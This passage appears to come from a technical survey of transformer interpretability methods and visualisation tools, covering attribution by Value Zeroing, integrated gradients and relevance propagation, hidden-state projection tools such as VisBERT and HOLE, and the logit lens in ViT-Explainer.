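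In a second test, the experimenters trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state. These probes used the mask token's vector to predict whether the missing word was singular or plural. They tended to do better in layers where Value Zeroing gave the deciding word a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after. The corresponding correlations were 0.10 and 0.08 for raw attention, and −0.96 and −0.99 for gradient×input. The experimenters concluded from the negative correlations that gradient methods are unreliable for studying single layers.

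We should expect a strongly negative correlation from gradients here. Once the mask token's vector encodes that "pictures" is plural, the prediction depends less on the vector at "pictures", so that word's gradient score should fall with depth while the probes improve. The probes' success also rises steadily through the layers, so any score that rises steadily will correlate with it.

The last test combined the layers by rollout and compared the result with the effect of blanking out each input word. Value Zeroing reached correlations of 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after, compared with 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI. These correlations are low and depend as much on rollout, which DecompX avoids, as on Value Zeroing. In one example, "The pictures of some hat were scaring Marcus" with "were" hidden, blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99. Value Zeroing highlighted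 "pictures", while the gradient methods tended to highlight "hat". All these tests trace the mask token's vector, and according to the paper, [CLS] was idle during fine-tuning, so they provide no direct evidence about a classifier that decides from [CLS].

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Value Zeroing compares two states, with and without a token's content, while integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path between two such states. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) devised the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to correct a fault in ordinary gradients. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, a small change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though the input is responsible for the whole score.

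The remedy is to start from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and move to the real input in a straight line. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance that the input has moved. For a score $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, entry $d$ of the input receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_d(x)=(x_d-x'_d)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_d}\,da$$

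In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the input gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. The contributions always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the contributions by adding up the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of $F(x)-F(x')$, which users can check by comparing the two values. When they applied the method to a convolutional network that classifies questions by answer type, it highlighted "how many" for numerical answers, but also "charles" for yes-or-no answers, which is an undesirable pattern for the classifier to use.

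The choice of baseline can change the explanation. Suppose a score is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 because its value doesn't change, and the second gets 1. Both attributions satisfy completeness. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because a user who doesn't already know the right explanation has no criterion for choosing the baseline.

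Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture as the baseline for images and vectors of zeros for text. They conceded that zeros don't correspond to any valid text, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. That argument is weaker inside BERT, where normalisation prevents hidden states from shrinking towards zero.

### Integrating through attention and the rest of the layer

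Suzuki and colleagues apply integrated gradients inside BERT by dividing each layer into two steps. The attention step turns the tokens' vectors into the outputs of 12 heads. The second step turns those outputs into the tokens' new vectors and includes the residual connections, both normalisations and the feed-forward network.

Integrated gradients explain a single number, but each step produces vectors. LIG therefore uses the distance that the output has moved from its position at the baseline. If $u_i(a)$ is a head's output for token $i$ at point $a$ on the path, this number is

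$$g_i(a)=\lVert u_i(a)-u_i(0)\rVert_2$$

Dividing each token's contribution by the total gives shares that sum to 1. Because the queries and keys move along the path with the values, the shares include a token's influence on the attention weights, which Value Zeroing leaves out. The shares don't show whether the movement favours any class.

Let $p_{ij}^h$ be the share of token $j$ in the output of head $h$ for token $i$, and $r_i^h$ the share of that head in the new vector of token $i$. The composition formula multiplies the two and adds up the results over the heads:

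$$\hat c_{ij}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}p_{ij}^{h}\,r_i^{h}$$

Suppose [CLS] has two heads. "Not" has a share of 0.6 in head 1 and 0.2 in head 2, and the heads have shares of 0.25 and 0.75 in the new [CLS] vector. "Not" then contributes 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.30. Half of this comes through each head, although the share of "not" is three times larger in head 1. An interface could show the contribution through each head.

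As a check, Suzuki and colleagues also integrate through the whole layer at once, which gives a reference share $c_{ij}$. The mismatch for token $i$ is

$$d_i=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(c_{ij}-\hat c_{ij}\right)^2}$$

They try two main baselines for the attention step. One sets all vectors to zero. The other starts every token's vector as a copy of token $i$'s when computing the shares for token $i$. All the value vectors are then the same, so each head returns token $i$'s value vector whatever the attention weights are. The integral measures what changes as the other tokens take on their real vectors. Token $i$'s vector stays the same, so its share is zero by construction. One variant estimates this missing share from a run with the zero baseline.

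### The test on 1,700 sentences

Suzuki and colleagues ran the check on a pre-trained BERT-base, using 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. They approximated each integral with 32 points and averaged the mismatch over sentences, layers and tokens. The table gives the three best combinations for each reference. "Start of attention" means the second step begins from the heads' outputs at the start of the attention path.

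| Whole-layer reference | Attention baseline | Baseline for the rest | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vector | Own vector | Zero | 0.214 |
| Own vector | Own vector | Start of attention | 0.214 |
| Own vector | Own vector, own share estimated | Zero | 0.239 |
| Zero | Own vector, own share estimated | Zero | 0.769 |
| Zero | Own vector, own share estimated | Start of attention | 0.770 |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | 0.777 |
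| Own vector, own share estimated | Own vector, own share estimated | Zero | 0.784 |
| Own vector, own share estimated | Own vector, own share estimated | Start of attention | 0.784 |
| Own vector, own share estimated | Zero | Zero | 0.791 |

Moving about 15% of the credit from one token to another would produce a mismatch of 0.214. We can only rank rows that use the same reference, because changing the reference changes both the target and the scale. The figures therefore don't show that the own-vector baseline is more than three times as good as the zero baseline.

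The test's design probably explains much of the gap. With the own-vector baseline, a token's own share is zero in both the reference and the composition, so the two always match on it. With a zero baseline, the reference also assigns credit to the token's old vector, which enters through the residual connection, but the composition holds that vector fixed during the second step and assigns it no credit there. Since the residual connection often dominates a layer, this omission alone could produce a large mismatch, though Suzuki and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

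Within each group, switching the second step's baseline changed the mismatch by at most about 0.001. Changing the attention baseline, or the estimate of the token's own share, changed it by 0.007 to 0.025. Suzuki and colleagues call the attention baseline the dominant factor, but the table leaves out the weaker combinations, so it doesn't show how much a poor choice would increase the mismatch. A tool should state its baseline next to the picture, since "contribution" means something different under each baseline.

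A small mismatch also doesn't show that the shares are faithful, because both sides of the comparison use integrated gradients. You et al. found almost no correlation between ordinary integrated gradients and the effect of hiding single tokens from a fine-tuned BERT (−0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB). Integrated gradients did better in the DecompX paper's masking tests.

### Relevance propagation and its rules

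Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, also requires its contributions to add up, but it uses rules instead of a path. It starts with the logit of a class and passes this quantity, called relevance, backwards through the network. For a linear component with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and outputs $z_j$, the usual rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

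where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If one input supplied 4 of an output of 6 and another supplied 2, they receive two thirds and one third of its relevance.

Transformers need further rules. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that gradient×input loses nearly all its relevance in layer normalisation, keeping only the fraction $1-\mathrm{Var}[x]/(\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, about a millionth survives. The paper's own method, CP-LRP, avoids the loss by holding the standard deviation constant, along with the attention weights, as DecompX does. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the rule for normalisation but sent relevance through the attention weights as well:

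| Operation | Rule in AttnLRP |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Divide in proportion to what each input supplied |
| Activation function | Pass all relevance to its input |
| Attention weight × value | Give half to each |
| Softmax | Use gradient×input, which may lose some relevance |
| Normalisation | Pass relevance back unchanged, with the standard deviation held constant |

If we hold the attention weights constant and keep the other rules, LRP divides the logit in effectively the same way as DecompX without biases. But LRP needs only one backward pass, which is a considerable advantage for a tool that must respond quickly to a click.

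It is less clear whether to send relevance through the attention weights, because the answer evidently depends on both the model and the test. Achtibat et al. removed words from IMDB reviews in both orders and measured the gap between the two curves for Llama 2-7b. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and rollout −0.64. You et al. found a different ranking for BERT. On SST, AttnLRP's correlation with the effect of hiding single tokens was only 0.22, against 0.52 for CP-LRP, although AttnLRP was slightly ahead when they removed many tokens in sequence. Most of CP-LRP's gain came from the middle and later layers. On the verb task of Arras et al., however, sending relevance through the weights gave better results for BERT.

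You et al. also showed that the half-and-half rule depends on how a program groups its multiplications. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients don't have this problem, because gradients depend only on the function the network computes.

Suzuki and colleagues present LIG partly as a way to avoid designing a rule for every operation. That concern is partly justified. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) describe AttnLRP's software as requiring a custom copy of each supported model. But their own program assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, and 47 rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, so most of the work no longer has to be repeated for each new model. Rules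 can still be incomplete. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that earlier methods failed to conserve relevance because they ignored positional encoding, the information about where each token stands.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) reuse AttnLRP's softmax approximation in another method that needs only one backward pass. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by masking words in IMDb reviews, with a score that combines the effects of removing the top-ranked words and of keeping only those words. Their method scored 30.2, integrated gradients 11.1 and rollout 7.1. They did not include AttnLRP as a baseline, so the result supports backward propagation more than any particular set of rules.

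### From LIG's picture to a classifier tool

LIG's picture has 12 panels side by side, one for each layer of BERT. In each panel, the vertical axis lists the tokens before the layer and the horizontal axis lists them after it. The size of each circle shows the size of the contribution. Red circles show a token's contribution to itself, and blue circles show contributions from other tokens. For this picture, LIG computes contributions by integrating through the whole layer with a zero baseline, not by using the two-step combination that had a mismatch of 0.214.

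Suzuki and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence about a firm whose drop in net income reflected weaker revenue. In the first panel, the large circles link neighbouring words. Around layer 4, "The firm's drop in net" draws more on the distant phrase "a decline of 19%". From layer 9, the circles become more even. They read this as a progression from local phrases to the whole sentence, but acknowledge they haven't measured it.

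To explain a classifier, a user would start with the [CLS] column in the last panel, which shows only which hidden states contributed to the final [CLS] vector. To trace these contributions back to the input words, the user would have to multiply the tables from all the layers, as Ferrando and colleagues do with ALTI before reading the token scores from the [CLS] entries. The own-vector baseline would be unsuitable for this because it gives [CLS] no share in its own new vector, so the trace would omit everything that [CLS] had gathered in earlier layers. The last step would also need a different target, such as the difference between two logits, to show which class a word supported.

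Computation is another obstacle. A sentence of 30 tokens needs 30 × 12 × 12 = 4,320 integrals for the attention steps alone, each with 32 gradient calculations. Suzuki and colleagues chose BERT-base partly to limit this computation. They did not test any classification decision. Their model had no trained classification head and they masked no words, so it is unknown whether a large circle in the [CLS] column marks a word that a label depends on.

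## Plotting hidden states layer by layer: VisBERT, InterpreT and T3-Vis

Value Zeroing and LIG measure how much one token's vector depends on another's within a layer. Other tools plot the vectors themselves. Each hidden state becomes a point, and the user moves through the layers to see which points move closer together and which separate. The plot reflects everything a layer does, including the feed-forward network, which attention displays leave out. It can show at which layer a model starts to treat two words or classes differently, but not which words caused the change.

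### VisBERT: a new map for every layer

*VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020) is a browser tool for BERT models that answer questions about a text. Because of Jain and Wallace's objections to attention, it plots hidden states instead. The models' output head scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer, so it uses the final vectors of all the tokens, not just that of [CLS].

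For BERT-base, VisBERT reduces each hidden state from 768 numbers to two by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For the $N$ tokens of one input at one layer, with average vector $\bar x$, the first direction $w_1$ and the plotted point $p_i$ are

$$w_1=\underset{\lVert w\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big((x_i-\bar x)\cdot w\big)^2,\qquad p_i=\big((x_i-\bar x)\cdot w_1,\ (x_i-\bar x)\cdot w_2\big)$$

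The second direction, $w_2$, is at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. VisBERT repeats the calculation for each layer of every input, so it can plot text the user has just typed in.

The user picks one of three question-answering datasets, chooses or enters an example, and moves through the layers with a slider. Colours distinguish the question, the predicted answer, the sentences needed to answer (the "supporting facts") and the rest of the text. The user can hide any of these groups.

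Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, had used the same plots to describe four phases in a successful prediction. One of their examples is a question about a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, to which the answer is "detention". In an early layer, words about schools form one cluster and country names form another. Later, "detention" joins "schools" and the countries that use it. The question's tokens then move next to the supporting fact, and in the last layer "detention" is separate from all the other tokens.

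The last phase is unsurprising, because the head can only select "detention" if its vector differs from the others in the direction that the head uses. A classifier that uses only [CLS] does not need its other tokens to differ in this way. The matching phase has some independent support from probes that Van Aken and colleagues trained to recognise supporting facts from the hidden states. On two of the three datasets, the probes improved towards the later layers. On HotpotQA, the hardest dataset, they did not reach high accuracy.

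Wrong answers follow two patterns. If the model is fairly confident, the phases look normal but centre on the wrong answer. In one example, where BERT answered "lectures", the plot shows the question's tokens beside a sentence that contains this word, while the true supporting fact does not stand out. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the model matched the question with the wrong fact. If the model has low confidence, the tokens often stay in one cloud through all the layers or remain grouped by topic as in the early layers.

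These patterns could help a user notice an error, but neither paper reports how many wrong answers show them or includes a user study. The explanation for "lectures" is also untested. VisBERT accepts edited text, so a user could test it by deleting the misleading sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

### InterpreT: the same word in two sentences

*InterpreT* (Lal, Ma and colleagues, 2021) links a plot of hidden states to several views of attention. The plot uses t-SNE, a nonlinear method designed to keep near neighbours together, and there is a separate map for each layer and each model. When the user selects a point, the tool keeps it highlighted in other layers and shows the sentence's labels and attention weights. When the user selects a group of points, the tool averages the attention statistics over the group. Another chart shows the average distance between chosen kinds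 of words at each layer.

A grid summarises each attention head with one of three statistics. The standard deviation of its attention weights shows how uneven they are. A correlation between those weights and another matrix can show whether the head follows grammatical links. A task-specific score can show, for example, how strongly a pronoun attends to the noun it might refer to.

One use case compares two models that pick out what a review comments on, such as "chocolate cake" in a restaurant review. Both models learned from laptop reviews, but one also received grammatical information. The model with grammatical information reached an F1 score of 0.51 on restaurant reviews, compared with 0.43 for the other. In the plot for the model without it, restaurant terms lie apart from laptop terms. In the other model's plot, some restaurant terms lie among the laptop terms, and the model does well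 on those examples. The plot shows where the model improved, but not whether the overlap caused the improvement.

In the second use case, BERT must decide whether a pronoun refers to a given person. The text begins "Fred watched TV while George went out to buy groceries", and has two versions, one in which "he" got back after an hour and one in which "he" got up. For "got back", BERT correctly accepts George and rejects Fred. For "got up", it accepts both, although only Fred is right.

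The views fit this half-correct result. With "got up", the point for "Fred" moves closer to "he", but "George" remains almost on top of "he". In one late head, "he" attends mainly to George in the first version and to both men in the second. Lal and colleagues cite the pair as evidence that changing one word alters the representations, but don't discuss the error. The views suggest that the model added Fred without dropping George, but don't explain why it kept George.

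Over the whole dataset, the distance chart shows that words the model judges to refer to the same person move closer together in the last layers, while other pairs move apart. The chart measures distance on the t-SNE maps, whose scale can change from layer to layer. Distances between the original 768-number vectors would have been stronger evidence. Lal and colleagues did not test the tool with users.

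### T3-Vis: from a cloud of documents to one mistake

*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) plots a whole dataset, with one point per document. This suits classifiers better, because a misclassified document may stand out among its neighbours. The user can colour and filter the points by true label, prediction or loss. An alternative plot shows how confident the model was about each document during training and how much that confidence varied. Selecting a document opens its text, and a grid shows the attention heads.

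The tool scores both heads and inputs with gradients. For a head with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, removal means setting them all to zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, the approximation on which Li and colleagues base their head score, estimates the resulting change in the validation loss $\mathcal L$ as

$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_m}$$

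The approximation extends the current slope to zero, so it can be wrong for a change this large. T3-Vis lets the user check it directly by clicking on a head to remove it and seeing the effect on the selected document. This intervention acts on a head rather than a word. For input tokens, the tool offers gradient×input and layer-wise relevance propagation, both computed for a chosen class.

In one case study, researchers from Li and colleagues' group examined a model that summarises news articles by selecting sentences. In the heads with the highest scores, tokens attended mostly to other occurrences of the same word, to tokens in the same sentence or to adjacent tokens. For example, almost all the attention from "photo" went to other instances of the word.

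In the other case study, the researchers looked for errors in a BERT-based classifier that sorts Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics. They found that misclassified documents far from the clusters of correct predictions often had wrong labels in the dataset, so they concentrated on mistakes inside those clusters and used gradient×input to see which words mattered for each class.

In one of two such mistakes the researchers describe, the model classified a document about jobs in Michigan as Sport instead of Business & Finance. The highlighted words included "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player", which the document listed as occupations. In the other, the main clues that a document belonged to Entertainment & Music were the names of two actors, but the model gave weight to other words. The researchers concluded that it lacked the necessary background knowledge.

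The first diagnosis is easy to test by replacing the three job titles and checking whether Sport loses its lead. Li and colleagues don't report doing this. The second is harder to establish, because low scores for the names don't show whether the model failed to recognise the actors or recognised them and relied on something else.

Li and colleagues interviewed five language-processing researchers before designing the tool and later held a focus group with 20. The group watched and discussed a demonstration, so its comments describe how useful participants expected the tool to be, not whether it helped them complete a task. Participants liked the attention display for long documents and found the input scores helpful. Some thought the tool would work best for classification, where documents form clearer clusters, and some worried that the projection loses information.

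### What two dimensions leave out

A PCA plot of hidden states can hide differences that determine the predicted label. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, but the classifier may rely on a direction with very little. Suppose two reviews have the vectors (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1), and the first two entries vary most across the dataset. A plot of those entries puts both reviews at the same point. If the class weights are (0, 0, 3), the reviews' logits are 3 and −3, so they receive opposite labels.

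Van Aken and colleagues compared their plots with clusters computed from the full vectors and found that they agreed. However, they chose the number of clusters to match what they saw in the plots and reported no measure of the agreement. They also picked PCA over two other methods, including t-SNE, because it produced the most distinct clusters, but distinct clusters don't show that PCA preserved the true distances.

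*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) displays this distortion. It plots one word from many sentences at each layer of BERT, and can draw lines between points that are nearest neighbours in the full space. A computational linguist tried it on three ambiguous words. For "strike", PCA put many true neighbours in different clusters. For "cell", PCA separated mobile phones from the other meanings, and in some layers also separated biological cells from prison cells. An ordinary scatterplot would not have shown the user that PCA had worked for "cell" but failed for "strike".

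The opposite error occurred for "post", where a version of UMAP, another nonlinear method, drew distinct clusters in the early layers even though the full vectors were all very similar. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) point out in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* that a few extreme vectors can also hide the structure among the rest. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token's vector is far longer than the others. Van Aken and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-2 and left the first token out of the projection.

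### Movement between layers

When a tool fits a separate projection to each layer, a token's position in one layer's plot can't be compared with its position in the next. Even the sign of a PCA axis is arbitrary, so a token can jump from (3, 1) to (−3, 1) although its vector hasn't changed. VisBERT users can reasonably compare which tokens are close together in each layer, but not the direction in which a token moved.

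One remedy is to use the same axes throughout. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) fit their projection to the starting vectors and apply it unchanged to every layer. Movement in the plot then has a consistent meaning, but the axes may miss a distinction that only appears in later layers. Pandey and colleagues use the plots only as illustrations and calculate all their measurements from the full vectors.

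*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) presents a tool that makes movement between layers its main subject. For a word generated by GPT-2, it draws the path of each earlier token through the layers, using t-SNE. Clicking on a layer adds arcs from the tokens that the selected token attends to, and thicker arcs mean larger weights. The size of each earlier word shows its influence on the generated word $g$:

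$$\mathrm{Influence}(i)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{g i}$$

This sum includes only direct attention from $g$. If information from "not" reaches $g$ through "good", the sum attributes it to "good". Rollout was designed to correct this error.

The tool's comparison mode draws the path of the same earlier token for two different generated words, and these paths can mislead. In one example the two paths for "of" diverge, most likely because of the projection. GPT-2 has a causal mask, so later words can't affect the vector at "of". If the text before it is the same, recomputing the vector gives the same result apart from rounding. Singh and Mueller attribute the divergence to GPT-2 recomputing the hidden states as the text grows, but they also warn that t-SNE can distort distances and that users should interpret the paths qualitatively.

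Even an accurate plot shows which tokens are similar, not where their information came from. Two tokens may be close because one received information from the other, because both received it from a third, or because they are in the same sentence. Van Aken and colleagues found that tokens clustered by sentence in layer 7 of a BERT model. When VisBERT places a question next to a fact, the user can't tell which of them changed, or whether the answer depends on their similarity. An attention graph at least shows a possible route for the information, and applying the classification head to a middle layer would show which class scores highest there.

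### HOLE: finding the clusters before drawing them

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids some of these problems by computing clusters from the full vectors and using PCA only to arrange the points on the screen. The method starts with every input as its own cluster and gradually raises a distance threshold. Two clusters merge when any member of one is within the threshold of any member of the other. A flow diagram shows the merging, with bands coloured by true class.

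Two scores compare the clusters $C_k$ with the true classes $T_j$ for $N$ inputs:

$$\mathrm{Purity}=\frac1N\sum_k\max_j|C_k\cap T_j|,\qquad \mathrm{Homogeneity}=\frac1N\sum_j\max_k|C_k\cap T_j|$$

Purity is high when each cluster contains one class, and homogeneity is high when each class stays in one cluster. Athreya and Rosen applied both measures to a vision transformer that labels small photographs from ten classes with 96% accuracy. Its 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11. They used 200 images, 20 per class, and averaged the results over three samples.

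| Layer | Clusters | Homogeneity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 197 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The classes appear to come together abruptly in the last two layers, but the choice of threshold may exaggerate this. For each layer, HOLE picks the threshold with the highest value of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Leaving all 200 images separate scores 0.715, while clusters that kept every class whole but merged the ten classes into five pairs would score 0.65. A middle layer could therefore separate animals from vehicles perfectly and still appear in the table as almost 200 fragments, so low homogeneity doesn't mean that the layer contains no information about the class.

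Athreya and Rosen also examined a BERT model that labels each token as a person, place, organisation, other name or ordinary word. As the threshold rises, the types merge quickly in layer 4 but stay separate for longer in layer 11. This result concerns the tokens' own vectors, so it is only weak evidence about what reaches [CLS] in a sentence classifier.

Heavy image noise lowered the vision model's accuracy from 95.8% to 68.3% and raised the number of clusters in the last layer from 33 to 128. Purity stayed at 0.95, so Athreya and Rosen conclude that classes break into pieces instead of mixing. But if 200 images form 128 clusters, at least 56 clusters contain a single image and are pure by definition. An image that HOLE plots inside another class's cluster is a natural candidate for closer study, but Athreya and Rosen don't trace any misclassified image back through the layers in their experiments.

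## Reading the class layer by layer in image classifiers: ViT-Explainer and its methods

The logit lens applies a model's own classification head to hidden states from earlier layers. This shows which label scores highest for each hidden state, whereas a plot of the states shows only which ones are similar. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 for language models, where it turns each hidden state into a prediction of the next word. In an image classifier, it produces a ranking of the classes. ViT-Explainer, a browser tool from April 2026, draws the class scores as curves across the layers.

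### The logit lens for a classifier

Let $c^{(l)}$ be the [CLS] vector after layer $l$, $W$ the class weights and $b$ the head's biases. The lens computes a logit for every class and takes the highest as the prediction at that layer:

$$z^{(l)}=W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(c^{(l)}\big)+b,\qquad \hat y^{(l)}=\underset{k}{\arg\max}\ z^{(l)}_k$$

LN is the final normalisation, which vision transformers apply just before the head. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output.

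The lens makes sense because of the residual connection. In a vision transformer, the final [CLS] vector is the vector after layer $l$ plus whatever the later layers add:

$$c^{(L)}=c^{(l)}+u^{(l+1)}+\dots+u^{(L)}$$

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that the lens effectively treats these later additions as zero. BERT normalises after each residual connection, so its final vector isn't a plain sum and the lens suits it less well.

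Suppose a 12-layer classifier has to tell huskies from wolves, and the picture shows a husky. To keep the arithmetic simple, we give [CLS] two entries and leave out normalisation and biases. The class weights are (2, 0) for "husky" and (1, 2) for "wolf".

| After layer | [CLS] vector | Husky logit | Wolf logit | Probability of husky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 8 | (2, 0.5) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
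| 12 | (2, 1.5) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.27 |

"Husky" leads at layer 8, but "wolf" has overtaken it by layer 12. Layers 9 to 12 added (0, 1) to the vector, which left the husky logit unchanged and raised the wolf logit by 2. A chart of probabilities alone would suggest that the model had lost evidence for "husky", the right answer, so it helps to look at the logits too. Neither chart shows which patches the addition came from.

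Researchers had measured such reversals before vision transformers existed. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) describes a convolutional network, VGG-16, with six extra classifiers trained on its earlier layers. The network mislabelled 41% of the test images. On 16% of all test images, its final answer was wrong even though at least one of the earlier classifiers was right, which the paper calls "overthinking". The 16% figure probably overstates how many errors the later layers caused, because one of six extra guesses would sometimes be right even if those layers did no harm.

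### Reading classes from image patches

The lens also works on patches, since their vectors have the same length as [CLS]. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat each row of the head's weight matrix $E$ as the prototype of a class. They multiply every token's hidden state by this matrix at every layer:

$$p_i^{(l)}=E\,x_i^{(l)}$$

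To measure how readable the right class is, they count the classes that score higher. If $k$ of the $|C|$ classes do, the identifiability score is

$$r=1-\frac{k}{|C|}$$

With 1,000 classes, a token scores 1 if the correct class ranks first and 0.95 if it ranks 51st. The average score can therefore be close to 1 even when very few predictions are correct.

Vilas and colleagues applied this to seven vision transformers, using five images per class from a dataset that marks which pixels belong to the object. Scores rose through the layers for both patches and [CLS]. After the last layer of ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model with patches 32 pixels wide, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patches.

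The model labelled only 81.7% of images correctly, but in 95.6% of images at least one patch ranked the right class first. At least three quarters of the mislabelled images therefore contained such a patch. This does not show that the model identified the right class in every case, because a 224-pixel image has 49 patches, which gives 49 chances of a match, and the head never uses the patches after the last layer.

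The experimenters then tested where the patches get this information. Blocking all attention between patches cut the rate from 60.7% to 0.1%, while stopping patches from attending to [CLS] did not change it. Patches evidently build up class information by attending to one another, and [CLS] collects it without contributing to the process.

Patches on the object showed the class in earlier layers than background patches did, but both showed it strongly in deeper layers. Removing the object's patches from the input lowered the rate among background patches only from 56.2% to 38.7%. Class information can therefore come from the surroundings alone, so a patch labelled "zebra" in a late layer may contain only grass.

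### What attention and the feed-forward network each add

Vilas and colleagues also projected the output of each component separately, before the residual connection adds it back. They counted how often this output gave the right class a higher logit than the component's input did. Attention beat chance on this measure in at least some layers, especially for [CLS]. The feed-forward networks beat chance mainly near the end of the model, usually around the second-to-last layer, and were below chance elsewhere.

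To explain the late peak, they treated the feed-forward network as a set of memories. Each neuron has input weights (the "key") that determine when it is active, and output weights (the "value") that it then adds to the token's vector. Multiplying a value by $E$ shows which classes it favours. One value in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 favoured racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball.

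For each token, they then took the five most active neurons and checked whether the correct class ranked in the top five for those neurons' values. In the second-to-last layer's feed-forward network, it did so significantly more often for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. The exception was a model that averages its patches instead of using [CLS]. The difference suggests where to look when a model misclassifies an image, but it is a correlation. A clear photograph could activate the right neurons and also be easy to classify for other reasons.

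The same projection yields a heatmap for any class. At a chosen layer, the method computes the cross-entropy loss of class $k$ from the [CLS] vector and scores patch $j$ by how much extra attention to it would reduce that loss:

$$s_j=-\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha_{\mathrm{CLS},j}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(E\,c^{(l)},\,k\big)$$

In one example, ViT-B/32 labels an impala as an ibex. A user can draw a map for each animal and compare the image regions that would favour each label.

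The researchers tested the maps, summed over layers, by removing patches and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. The maps did slightly worse than an established method that combines attention and gradients. When the researchers removed the least important patches first, the area was 83.6% for the new maps and 84.5% for the established method. When they removed the most important first, where a lower area is better, it was 41.3% for the new maps and 39.3% for the established method. The new maps were still informative, since the model kept its accuracy after losing up to 60% of the lowest-ranked patches.

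Probes trained separately on each layer often recovered the class more accurately than the classification head did. But the probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision, so a trained probe can find information that the classifier does not use.

### ViT-Explainer

*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) combines the logit lens with an animated tour of a vision transformer. The user uploads an image and watches the tool turn it into patch vectors. The tour then steps through an encoder layer, filling in the attention matrix one row at a time and showing the residual additions and the feed-forward network as operations on vectors. A free mode lets the user go straight to any patch, head or layer.

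The attention view shows each head's weights as a matrix and as shading over the picture. Hovering over a patch or [CLS] shows how it divides its attention, and the user can switch heads and layers. The class view plots each class's logit as a curve across layers. It initially shows the top predicted classes, and the user can choose others in a side panel. In the husky example, a user could select the two animals and find the layer where their curves cross.

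ViT-Explainer runs FlexiViT-Large, a pre-trained model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, but shrinks each image to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into nine patches. With the [CLS] token, this gives a 10 by 10 attention matrix, small enough to show every weight on screen. A standard grid of 14 by 14 patches would need a 197 by 197 matrix.

This choice suits teaching better than diagnosis. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the model may recognise a dog but get its breed wrong at this resolution, and that its attention may differ from that of a standard model. If the tool shows "wolf" overtaking "husky", the coarse grid may be the cause, and the same model might label the full-sized photograph correctly.

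Six computer science students, five of whom already knew about transformers, tested the tool. Each spent about 20 minutes on a guided tour and free exploration, then filled in questionnaires and gave an interview. The tool averaged 90.42 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, and every participant scored it above 85. The average workload rating was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. Mental demand was higher, at 4.00, and frustration was lower, at 1.17.

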